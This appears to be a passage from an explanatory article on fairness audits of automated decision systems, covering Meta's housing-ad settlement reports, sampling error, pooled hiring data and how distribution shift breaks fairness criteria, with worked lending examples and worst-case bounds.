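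The third report described a fault in the measurements. Meta estimates each ad's eligible audience from a sample, normally of 6,000 users, but its software often returned too few. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, only 73.2% of samples were full, and about one in ten had fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse was reassured that over 99.7% had at least 385 users, enough to estimate a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence. But the stricter variance limit is itself only five points, so a sample of 385 users is a poor basis for deciding whether an ad meets it.

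Sampling can raise or lower measured coverage. In the synthetic data for the third report, race coverage at the 5% limit was 61.3% for the full audience and averaged 58.3% in Meta's samples. In the previous report's data, Guidehouse found that coverage was higher in the samples, at 43.6% compared with 39.2% for the full audience. Meta's actual coverage at that limit in late 2023 was 58.8%, only two points above its target of 56.8%. The sampling differences came from synthetic ads, so they do not show that Meta missed its target on real ones. Guidehouse estimated how much the undersized samples could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta had beaten every target by more than that amount.

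The race figures are more uncertain because Meta does not record its users' race. It estimates race from surname and postal area, and assigns a person to a group when the estimated probability passes 50%. In Guidehouse's tests, changing this cut-off changed coverage. Meta also adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. When it processed the same synthetic data 30 times, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average, the noise made ads look worse. In that test, it cut coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, so it probably made the targets harder to meet. Still, the 81.3% figure measures coverage for estimated groups, and coverage for people's actual race cannot be worked out from it.

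Meta replaced the faulty sampling software on 16 January 2024. Guidehouse disclosed in its fourth report that the calculation had also left out some housing ads that advertisers had labelled as credit or employment ads as well. So for a time the figures did not cover the whole population in the agreement, although Meta still passed when Guidehouse put the missing ads back.

In its fifth report, which covers May to August 2024, Guidehouse found that race coverage had risen to 83.8% and sex coverage was almost unchanged. Neither figure deteriorated noticeably over the 20 months of results, but Meta was continuously adjusting delivery under a court order, so the stability is weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is correcting it.

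The settlement scheduled court oversight until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case summary, last updated in January 2025, lists only the five reports, which do not cover the final 22 months of that period. Meta also announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that it had extended the system to employment and credit ads, but the settlement's targets never applied to those. Anyone claiming that housing ads are still within the limits needs new measurements, because the old obligation does not show what Meta does after it expires.

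### Sampling error in the starting figure

A general difficulty, as with Meta's short samples, is that a prediction usually starts from an audit result, and every audit result is partly luck.

Consider a model that selects exactly half of each group in the long run. An auditor who checks 500 people per group might find 51% selected in one and 48% in the other. The standard error of the difference, which measures its typical random variation, is

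√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

Across many such audits, the differences would average zero, because each group would have the higher rate equally often. But auditors generally report the size of the gap regardless of direction, and that size averages about 0.8 times the standard error, or 2.5 points. About one audit in nine would show a gap above five points, even though the model's true rates are equal. The average gap between the highest and lowest rates grows as more groups are compared, and would be about 4.6 points with four groups of 500.

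Small samples can hide real gaps too. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 75% in group B. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when the groups are equal (its *significance level*). The number needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25)/0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. All 1,090 people must be qualified, because a true positive rate is calculated only from qualified people. In the lender's group B, where 40% would repay, the auditor would need about 2,725 applicants to get that many. A larger group A helps only somewhat, because the smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. With five times as many repayers in group A as in group B, the auditor would still need about 690 repayers in group B.

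The invented lender's results were exact by assumption. If they had come from a sample of 1,000 applicants per group, the lender might only just be passing both criteria. The true positive rates would be based on 500 repayers in group A and 400 in group B. The measured gap between them would be zero, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about −5.3 to +5.3 points, slightly beyond the margin on both sides. The interval for the impact ratio of 0.88 would run from 0.80 to 0.97.

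Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't show that the groups are equal, because the smaller the audit, the less likely it is to detect a real gap. A better test is whether the whole confidence interval for the gap, conventionally 90%, lies inside the margin. If the lender's true positive rate were actually 80% in both groups, the auditor would need about 1,100 repayers per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under five points.

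Chance affects the follow-up measurement as well. Suppose the model and the applicants do not change, the groups' error rates remain exactly equal, and next year's auditor again samples 1,000 people per group. There is about a 10% chance that at least one of the two error-rate gaps will measure more than five points. If the claim is about the measured result, this uses up the auditor's 10% allowance for being wrong, leaving no room for errors caused by recessions or advertising campaigns. To reduce this risk, the lender could count every application instead of sampling, or the auditor could widen the margin. Checking every month would raise the chance of a false alarm, which a monitoring plan has to allow for.

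### When an overall pass hides failures

Pooling data from different jobs, branches or products can conceal the disparities auditors are looking for. Auditors still have a reason to pool, because larger samples reduce sampling error.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) shows this in real hiring decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each position, a model scored the applicants' play and either recommended them or did not. Positions had thousands of applicants on average, so employers were unlikely to look at anyone the model had not recommended.

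Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.525/0.583, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the data and found nothing alarming.

The Stanford team then tested each position separately. They counted *adverse impact* only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For the second condition they computed

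z = (s₁ − s₂)/√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most-selected group and the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Suppose a model recommends 50% of one group and 39% of another, a ratio of 0.78. With 100 applicants in each group, z is about 1.6 and the position escapes. With 200 in each, z is about 2.2 and it fails.

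Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, and a correction designed to keep them to about 5% of flagged positions reduced the count to 82, or 10.6%. Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian candidates, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of their applications. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

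Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of this again. Only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. A model that selects too many people from a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, for example, can look balanced on average, as Bana, a co-author of the study, told Dunham (2026) for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

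The result is also a reason to be cautious about predictions made before deployment. The company tries to remove bias from each model it builds, and outside researchers it funded had found that the seven models they inspected were trained under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not say whether any of those seven later failed. But the company's efforts evidently did not prevent adverse impact among real applicants for a tenth of the positions.

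The study covers only one vendor, whose game-based method is unusual, and it follows applicants only as far as the recommendation, so it cannot show who got the jobs. Over 60% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers expect their count to be too low because they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. Adverse impact alone does not prove that an employer broke the law.

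### Choosing what to pool

A pooled result also depends on how people are spread across a model's uses. Suppose the invented lender offers car loans and home loans, and approves 50% of group A for each. It approves 50% of group B for car loans but only 35% for home loans, where fewer of that group's applicants would repay. If 60% of group B's applications are for car loans, the group's overall selection rate is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.44. The pooled impact ratio is again 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88, although the ratio for home loans is 0.70.

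Now suppose a new housing development attracts group B, and only 30% of the group's applications are for car loans. The group's overall rate falls to 0.395 and the ratio to 0.79. The lender fails, even though nothing has changed within either product.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose one job accepts 60% of applicants from each group and another accepts 40% from each. If four-fifths of group A apply for the first job, four-fifths of group B apply for the second, and the rest of each group applies for the other job, the overall acceptance rates are 56% for A and 44% for B, again a ratio of 0.79.

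Under New York City's hiring rules, as Bommasani and colleagues read the guidance, a vendor may give its auditor data from several employers, and the official worked example appears to merge all of it into one set of ratios. An employer that relied on such an audit would learn little about its own vacancies. The researchers recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

If the data is split by branch, a small branch may never have 1,090 creditworthy applicants from each group. One way around this is Meta's coverage metric, which evaluates each ad separately and sets a target for the share that must pass. A lender with many branches could do the same, but the auditor would also have to decide whether the target counts branches or applicants. In the hiring data, about one position in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants, so a target of "90% of positions" would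 look nearly met even though those positions received about a quarter of Black candidates' applications.

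## Which changes break which fairness criterion

The lender's auditor has predicted that in 2027 the impact ratio will be at least 0.8 and the two groups' error rates will differ by at most five percentage points. Some changes would break only the limit on the impact ratio, and others only the limit on the difference in error rates. Before judging how likely the prediction is to fail, the auditor needs to know which changes could break each limit.

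### When a disparity stays the same

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which an unchanged model will show the same disparity in a new setting as in the old one. The conditions come largely from *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019).

G is a person's group, V is the features the model uses, Y is the outcome, and S is the setting, which here is the period (0 for the audit, 1 for later). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar | means "among people with the same".

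- The demographic parity gap stays the same if V ⊥ S | G. Within each group, applicants have the same mix of features in both periods, so the model approves the same share of them.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if V ⊥ S | Y, G. In each group, people who would repay have the same mix of features as before, and so do people who would not. The numbers of each may change.
- The error rate for people with given features stays the same if Y ⊥ S | V. People with the same features repay as often as before.

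The average error rate can rise even when the condition on errors holds. If applicants who are hard to judge become more common, the model makes mistakes more often overall, even though its accuracy for each kind of applicant has not changed.

A causal diagram makes the conditions easier to check. The auditor writes down the variables and draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. Then the auditor adds S, with an arrow to every variable whose dependence on its own causes may change between the periods. A condition holds if every path between its two variables is closed. (The formal name for this check is *d-separation*.)

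In the earlier example of label shift, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Disease causes symptoms, so the diagram contains the path S → Y → V. To check demographic parity, the auditor compares people in the same group regardless of outcome. The path is open, because a rise in disease changes how common the symptoms are in the group, so the model may flag a different share of its patients. To check equalized odds, the auditor compares people in the same group with the same outcome. Fixing Y closes the path, because sick patients have the same symptoms as before.

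Fixing a variable usually closes the paths that run through it, unless it is a *collider*, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. Suppose the features V cause the outcome Y, as when a low income makes someone miss payments, and the period S also affects Y directly (V → Y ← S), which is concept shift. If the auditor ignores Y, the path is closed, and demographic parity still holds because the applicants' files have not changed. Fixing Y opens the path. In a bad year some people with good files default too, so defaulters have better files on average than last year's. The model therefore approves a larger share of them, which raises the false positive rate.

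| If this is the only change | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Error rate for people with the same group and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the groups | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Features (covariate shift) | May change | May change | Stays the same |
| Base rates (label shift) | May change | Stays the same | May change |
| Link from features to outcome (concept shift) | Stays the same | May change | May change |

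Predictive parity, which compares the share of approved people who repay in each group, is safe only when nothing changes except the groups' sizes. The other changes can all alter who is approved or how often those people repay.

An arrow from S to Y means label shift if the outcome causes the features, and concept shift if the features cause the outcome. The causal direction is often clear in medicine but not in lending, where the lender's result in a recession depends on it.

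### A downturn with two possible results

Suppose a downturn in 2027 cuts group B's base rate from 40% to 25% and spares group A. In one version, the downturn shows in the applications. People who can no longer repay have files like those of earlier non-repayers, with lost jobs and missed bills, and people who can still repay look as they did before. This is label shift. The model still approves 80% of group B's repayers and 20% of its non-repayers, so the group's selection rate is

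0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35,

and the impact ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. The lender fails the four-fifths test while equalized odds holds exactly.

In another version, the files do not show the downturn, because applicants report last year's income, which does not indicate whose employer is about to close. Suppose the job losses affect would-be repayers at random, whether or not the model would have approved them. Group B's base rate again falls to 25%, but the model receives the same files as before and approves the same 44%.

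| Per 1,000 applicants in group B | Before | Downturn shows in files | Downturn does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 250 | 250 |
| Would repay, and approved | 320 | 200 | 200 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 120 | 150 | 240 |
| Approved in all | 440 | 350 | 440 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Share of approved who repay | 73% | 57% | 45% |
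| Impact ratio | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The impact ratio is now safe, but equalized odds fails because group B's false positive rate is 12 points above group A's. Although the higher rate means more loans for group B, it is a disadvantage because the extra loans go to people who will default.

An auditor who forecasts that group B's base rate will drop to 25% therefore can't yet tell which criterion will fail. The auditor also has to forecast whether the trouble behind the drop will show up on the application form. In a real recession, some of it probably would and some wouldn't, and both criteria could then fail.

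Violating a condition does not always change the disparity. A downturn endangers demographic parity when it affects one group more than the other. If the visible downturn had also cut group A's base rate by 15 points, from 50% to 35%, the model would have approved 41% of group A and 35% of group B. The gap would still be six points, as it was in the audit, and the impact ratio would be 0.85.

### A change in the mix of applicants

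Equalized odds can also fail with no change in base rates, as it did after the advertising campaign aimed at younger people. A shift in occupations can do the same. Suppose that two-thirds of group B's would-be repayers are salaried and one-third are self-employed. The model approves 90% of the salaried repayers and 60% of the self-employed ones, whose income is harder to document. Group B's true positive rate is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6, which is the 80% that the audit found. Then a large employer starts using contractors, and the proportions swap. The rate becomes

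1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.70.

Group A's true positive rate is still 80%, so the gap is ten points, twice the margin. The condition V ⊥ S | Y, G has failed because group B's repayers no longer have the same mix of features. If 40% of group B would still repay and its false positive rate is still 20%, its selection rate falls to 40% and the impact ratio to 0.80. That ratio just meets the four-fifths rule, so an auditor who checked only that rule would pass the lender.

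*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) expresses the overall equalized-odds gap as an average of the gaps within each subpopulation, weighted by how common each one is. A model that is fair to nine-tenths of the audited population and unfair to the rest will therefore look fair in the audit, but its overall gap will grow if the rest become nine-tenths of the population.

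The lender's audit result could have come from either of two situations. In the first, the model approves 80% of group A's repayers in both occupations. Group B's approval rate is then 10 points higher than group A's among salaried repayers and 20 points lower among self-employed repayers, and the audit found no gap because these differences happened to cancel in the overall rates. In the second, the model approves 90% of salaried and 60% of self-employed repayers in both groups, and group A has the original mix of occupations, so the model treats the two groups the same within each occupation.

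An and colleagues prove that a model with equal error rates within every subpopulation remains fair when the subpopulations change in size. But their formula weights both groups by the same mix of subpopulations. If the shift to contract work affects only group B, the lender's gap grows to ten points even when the model treats both groups identically within each occupation. An auditor who wants to forecast equalized odds therefore needs the true positive rate for each occupation and a forecast of each group's mix of occupations.

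These rates are hard to estimate. In a sample of 1,000 group B applicants, only about 133 would be self-employed repayers, and the 95% confidence interval around their 60% rate would extend about eight points either way. If an occupation was absent from the audit, the auditor has no rate to put into the formula. An and colleagues call this a domain shift and found it harder to handle than a change in proportions.

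### Two medical models in new settings

Real changes seldom affect only one arrow in a causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. The model used a patient's photographs, age and sex to recognize 26 skin conditions, plus a category for everything else. They then tested it on new US cases, on 1,843 cases from Colombia and on 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions.

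| Age | US | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

An auditor who saw only the US results would have passed the model, since the age groups were within about a point of each other. In Colombia the age gap was almost 13 points, and in the Australian data it was more than 21. The gap between men and women stayed small in both places. So did the gap between skin types in Colombia, though few patients there had the darkest skin.

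To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a diagram in which age and sex influence both the disease and the photographs, and the disease influences the photographs. Then they tested for each possible arrow from S. Comparing raw disease rates would have been misleading, because the Colombian patients were older and older people get different skin conditions. So they reweighted the patients to match on age and sex before comparing diseases, and on age, sex and disease before comparing photographs.

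All three arrows were present in Colombia. The patients were older than in the US, three of the 27 categories differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same disease. For example, older women with a common kind of benign growth had a median of three photographs per case in the US and five in Colombia. Because there are arrows into every variable, none of the conditions for a stable disparity holds.

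The researchers also built a model to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days, using the first 24 hours of their records. They trained it on 17,641 patients in general intensive-care units and tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units at the same hospital. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both settings, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other ages in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units.

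The tests detected an effect of unit type on age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments, but no direct effect on laboratory results or length of stay. The second finding is weaker evidence, because such tests can miss real differences. The researchers think the underlying cause was the reason for admission, which was not available to the model. Heart patients, for example, differ from trauma patients in nearly all of these characteristics.

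No single remedy covered these mixtures, because each remedy works only if certain arrows are missing from the diagram. A standard correction for label shift requires a given disease to look the same everywhere, and in Colombia it did not. The method in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* searches for a set of features that passes the check on the diagram, then trains a fair model only on those features. No set passed for the intensive-care model, so the method would have no features to train on.

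Correcting the model before moving it to the cardiac units made it less fair there. The team adjusted the intensive-care predictions to satisfy equalized odds across ages in the general units, which nearly eliminated the equalized-odds gap in those units and cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. Amsterdam's reweighting also worked in tests but failed in the pilot, possibly because of a similar mixture of changes.

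These experiments compare places and wards, and a year at one lender may well bring a milder change than a move from general medicine to cardiology. The diagrams were the researchers' own assumptions, which they call illustrative. Still, the mixtures of changes are unsurprising. In one example from the paper, a new camera can change both the pictures and who has access to an examination, and hence how ill the patients are. A lender that launches a phone app should expect a similar mixture.

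### When decisions change the people

The changes so far have come from outside the system, but a loan can also change the borrower's finances and therefore the outcome the lender was trying to predict. In an example from *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a loan may keep an applicant at risk of insolvency solvent. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for cases where a prediction influences what it predicts.

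Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that deploying a model can break a fairness criterion even if the population never changes. In their example, a model uses only income to predict whether loan applicants will become homeowners. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance of buying a home without a loan and an 81% chance with one, since a loan multiplies the odds by ten. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in each group, so about 45% buy homes. The model predicts that no low-income applicant will buy a home, so it is right about 55% of them in both groups.

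Suppose loan officers then use the prediction to find people who need help, and approve 60% of the low-income applicants in the poorer group. About 61% of these applicants now buy homes, so the prediction that they won't is right for only 39% of them, while it is still right for 55% in the other group. Demographic parity still holds because the model makes the same predictions as before. But predictive parity fails because the loan officers acted on those predictions, and equalized odds can fail for the same reason. This effect may be larger when the model is more useful to the loan officers.

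Mishler and Dalmasso recommend criteria based on what would happen under a fixed decision, such as whether a person would buy a home without the loan. The invented lender's criterion is already of this kind, because "would repay" means "would repay if approved", so the lender avoids this problem.

Decisions can also change who qualifies next time. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of lending. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. Someone with a probability ρ of repaying can therefore expect a change of

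Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. The model leaves the scores of rejected applicants as they were. Multiplying Δ by the share of the group at each score and by the share of those people the lender approves, then adding up, gives the change in the group's average score.

If a default costs a lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender makes money on average only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose that in one group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 50% chance. The lender approves the people most likely to repay first.

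| Share of the group approved | Who gets loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | The best risks | +10.5 |
| 50% | Also the middle tier | +12.8 |
| 80% | Also three-fifths of the lowest tier | +1.5 |
| 90% | Also four-fifths of the lowest tier | −2.3 |

A fairness criterion that raises this group's approval rate from 20% to 50% helps the group, but one that raises it to 90% lowers the group's average score because so many of the additional borrowers default. Demographic parity could raise the rate that far if the other group were much larger and the lender wanted to approve about 90% of it. Liu and colleagues prove that under both demographic parity and equal opportunity, a group's scores can improve, stagnate or decline, and that neither criterion is better in every setting. Equal opportunity can even lead a lender to make fewer loans to the disadvantaged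 group than it would if it only maximized profit.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested its model on the distribution of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the expected average score of black borrowers, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither criterion lowered it. The scores were real, but the paper assumed that borrowers gain 75 points by repaying and lose 150 by defaulting, so the results show what could happen under those assumptions.

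A lender's own loans change the scores that borrowers come back with. This matters for a fairness forecast because the same threshold will then approve a different share of each group.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used simulations to extend the lending model to many rounds, as Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. A lender bound by equal opportunity gave the disadvantaged group many more loans than a profit-maximizing lender did. But the credit-score gap between the groups widened, so whether the disadvantaged group was better off depends on whether one measures loans or credit scores.

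The simulated lender also equalized true positive rates in every round without equalizing them over the whole run. For example, suppose a lender approves 90% of repayers in both groups in a generous year and 50% in both in a cautious one. If 800 of group A's 1,000 repayers apply in the generous year and 800 of group B's 1,000 apply in the cautious one, the two-year rates are 82% for A and 58% for B. The lender would meet a five-point limit on the gap between groups in each year but exceed it over the two years combined.

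### How far the evidence for feedback goes

These results are theoretical and depend heavily on their assumptions. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapted the lending model of Liu and colleagues to study when a lender would do better by giving fairness more weight. In one version, where the criterion never lowers any group's approvals, this happens if borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group cost the lender less after a loan than after a rejection. Some weight on fairness then leaves both sides better off. But if the lender cares about accuracy rather than profit, its results can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy and therefore easier to classify.

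*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a loan market in which people apply less after being refused. When the lender aimed for equal opportunity, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed to equalize the groups' wealth, nearly everyone received a loan, and the most equal version kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. But in this simulation a default leaves the borrower no poorer. In Liu and colleagues' model, a default hurts the borrower twice as much as repayment helps, and that penalty made generous lending harmful. Whether a model shows generous lending helping or harming borrowers therefore depends largely on what it assumes about defaults.

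Palit and colleagues also explain why nobody can answer this question with ordinary credit data. Each dataset comes from a lender using one fixed rule, so there is no policy change to compare, and the data include no repeated applications. Running a rule expected to hurt a group just to measure the harm would be unethical.

Some studies come closer to direct measurement by starting from real records. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024) uses Swiss records on about 100,000 unemployed people and six kinds of job programme to simulate how two ways of assigning people to programmes would affect the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men. That gap was 3.9 percentage points (43.6% of women and 39.7% of men). Because the records show how people fared in each programme, the study can estimate responses that the lending models assume.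 *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses data from the German public employment service to illustrate limits on how far trial results can generalize when predictions affect who gets training. Neither study measures a fairness criterion before and after a system's decisions changed its population. Most of this work is "what-if" analysis, the term *FairSense* (2025) uses for its own simulations of lending and other systems.

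Changes in credit scores are probably a minor threat to the lender's one-year prediction, because few borrowers will take a loan, repay or default, and apply again within 2027. Discouraged applicants could affect it sooner. Over several years feedback has more time to build up, but as Liu and colleagues point out, the effects of the wider economy may then outweigh it.

### Is a changed base rate the model's fault?

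Someone defending the lender could say that the model was not unfair in the visible downturn. The model approved 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, before and after the downturn. Group B received fewer loans because fewer of its members could repay, which the defender would blame on the economy.

Even if that objection is right, the auditor's prediction was wrong, because the auditor predicted a ratio of at least 0.8 and the ratio was 0.70. The objection is about who is responsible and what the lender should do next, and the answers depend on which criterion one thinks matters.

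Supporters of equalized odds can accept the objection, since their criterion held throughout the downturn. The self-employed applicants are harder for them to explain. The lender was wrongly refusing 40% of creditworthy self-employed people. It could reduce these errors, for example by accepting tax returns as proof of income, even if, as in the downturn, the applicants had changed and the model had not. Hardt and colleagues saw it as a merit of their approach that it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can improve them.

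Supporters of demographic parity dispute that the base rate is a neutral fact. As Valdrighi and colleagues summarize the debate, some researchers attribute the conflict between accuracy and fairness to real differences in qualifications, and others to labels biased against the disadvantaged group. Such bias is more plausible in a caseworker's opinion that a file is suspicious than in a record of a missed payment. But a lender can also help create the differences it measures. In the delayed-impact example, a profit-maximizing lender raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. If half of another group were excellent risks, the lender would raise that group's average by about 26 points, widening the gap between the groups by nearly 16 points in one round. *Algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* (2022) more broadly criticizes judging models on snapshots of past data,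 in isolation from their social context. However, in the delayed-impact example, demographic parity itself lowers a group's scores when it forces the lender to make too many bad loans.

People who favour calibration, as Northpointe did in effect when it defended COMPAS, want equal treatment for people with equal risk. In support of this view, Valdrighi and colleagues restate the result that a decision-maker's loss-minimizing cutoff depends on the costs and on how likely a person with given features is to repay, not on how many such people there are. So a change in the number of risky applicants is no reason to move the cutoff.

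Label shift changes each applicant's chance of repaying. When group B's base rate falls from 40% to 25%, the odds of repayment halve for every applicant in the group, so someone the model rates at 70% now has a 54% chance. A supporter of calibration would conclude that the scores have become too generous to group B and would lower them.

The camps would therefore have the lender respond to the same downturn in incompatible ways. To restore the impact ratio, it must approve more people in group B, including more who are likely to default. To keep equalized odds, it should leave the cutoff unchanged. To restore calibration, it must approve fewer people in group B, which would push the impact ratio below 0.70 and the group's true positive rate below 80%.

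## Working out how large the disparity could become

A lender may know that a downturn could push the impact ratio below 0.8 without knowing how severe the downturn would have to be. To quantify the disparity, an auditor can calculate the worst gap that a shift of a given size could cause, run the model on past or invented applicants, or estimate the gap from new applications before anyone knows who will repay. All three methods depend on assumptions about how the population changes, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate badly wrong.

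### The worst case under label shift

In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) imagine that an adversary chooses the new population, subject to a cap on how much it may differ from the old one. They look for a *bound*, a level that the disparity cannot exceed whatever the adversary chooses, so they don't have to predict how the population will change.

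Under label shift, the derivation is short. If a group's base rate rises by one point, one applicant in a hundred changes from a non-repayer to a repayer, and that applicant's chance of approval rises from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. For the invented lender, those rates are 20% and 80%, so each point of base rate moves the selection rate by 0.6 points. The gap between two groups cannot widen by more than their two movements added together:

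new gap ≤ old gap + Σ (change in base rate) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The sum runs over the groups, and every change counts as positive. (For three or more groups, Chen and colleagues add up the gaps between all pairs, so they multiply the sum by the number of groups minus one.)

In the downturn that shows in the files, group B's base rate falls by 15 points and group A's does not change. The bound is 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.15. In this case, 50% of group A and 35% of group B are approved, so the gap equals the bound.

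The bound is exact here because only one group moved, and it moved away from the other. If group A's base rate had also fallen by 15 points, the bound would be 0.24, although the real gap would still be 0.06. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the bound was close to the simulated disparity when the groups' selection rates moved in opposite directions and too high when they moved together.

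An auditor willing to forecast directions as well as sizes does not need the bound. Asiaee and Aryan give an exact formula for the future gap under label shift. Because the lender's error rates are the same in both groups, the formula reduces to 0.6 times the difference between the groups' base rates.

This kind of shift affects more accurate models more. A model that approved people at random would have equal true and false positive rates, so a change in base rates would not affect its disparity. Suppose the lender improved its model until it approved 90% of repayers and only 10% of non-repayers. The impact ratio would start at 0.84, and the same downturn would cut it to 0.60, compared with 0.70 for the original model. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee that fairness will carry over.

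### The base rate at which the lender fails

The auditor can also work backwards from the limit to the largest shift the lender could survive. If group A does not change, the model goes on approving 50% of it and must therefore approve at least 40% of group B. With b for group B's base rate,

0.2 + 0.6b ≥ 0.4, so b ≥ 1/3.

Group B's base rate was 40% in the audit, so it can fall by almost seven points before the lender fails the impact ratio test. To forecast the impact ratio under label shift, the auditor has to forecast whether at least a third of group B's applicants in 2027 would repay.

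If group A changes too, the break-even point moves:

| Group A's base rate | Group A's selection rate | Lowest base rate for group B that keeps the ratio at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 56% | 41% |

In the last row, group A does better while group B stays at 40%. The impact ratio falls to 0.79 and the lender fails the test, even though nobody in group B is worse off.

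Sampling error makes the break-even point uncertain. An audit with 400 repayers from group B would estimate the 80% true positive rate to within about four percentage points. If the true positive rate were actually 76%, the break-even base rate would be 36%.

Equalized odds also has break-even points, but not in the base rate, because label shift doesn't change error rates. In the earlier example, the model approved 90% of group B's salaried repayers and 60% of its self-employed ones, while group A's true positive rate was 80%. Group B's true positive rate stays within five percentage points of group A's as long as the self-employed make up between a sixth and a half of group B's repayers, and in the audit they made up a third.

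### The worst case under covariate shift

When the mix of applicants changes, a single number such as the base rate no longer describes the shift. Chen and colleagues give each kind of applicant a weight ω, its share of the group in the new population divided by its share in the old one. A weight of 1.2 means that kind's share has grown by 20%. The weights average 1 over the old population, and their variance, V, measures how much the mix has changed. The bound then follows in three steps.

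1. The change in a group's selection rate equals the covariance between the weights and the model's decisions. The rate rises if the kinds of people the model approves have become more common.
2. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The standard deviation of the weights is √V.
3. An approval probability lies between 0 and 1, so if it averages β across the group, its standard deviation is at most √(β(1 − β)).

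Adding the largest possible change for each group gives

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √(β(1 − β) × V),

where β is the group's selection rate in the audit. The term is largest when β is one half, so a group is most sensitive when the model approves about half of it.

Suppose V is 0.04 in both groups, which would be the case if half of each group belonged to kinds that became 20% more common and half to kinds that became 20% less common. The bound is

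0.06 + √(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.04) + √(0.44 × 0.56 × 0.04) ≈ 0.26.

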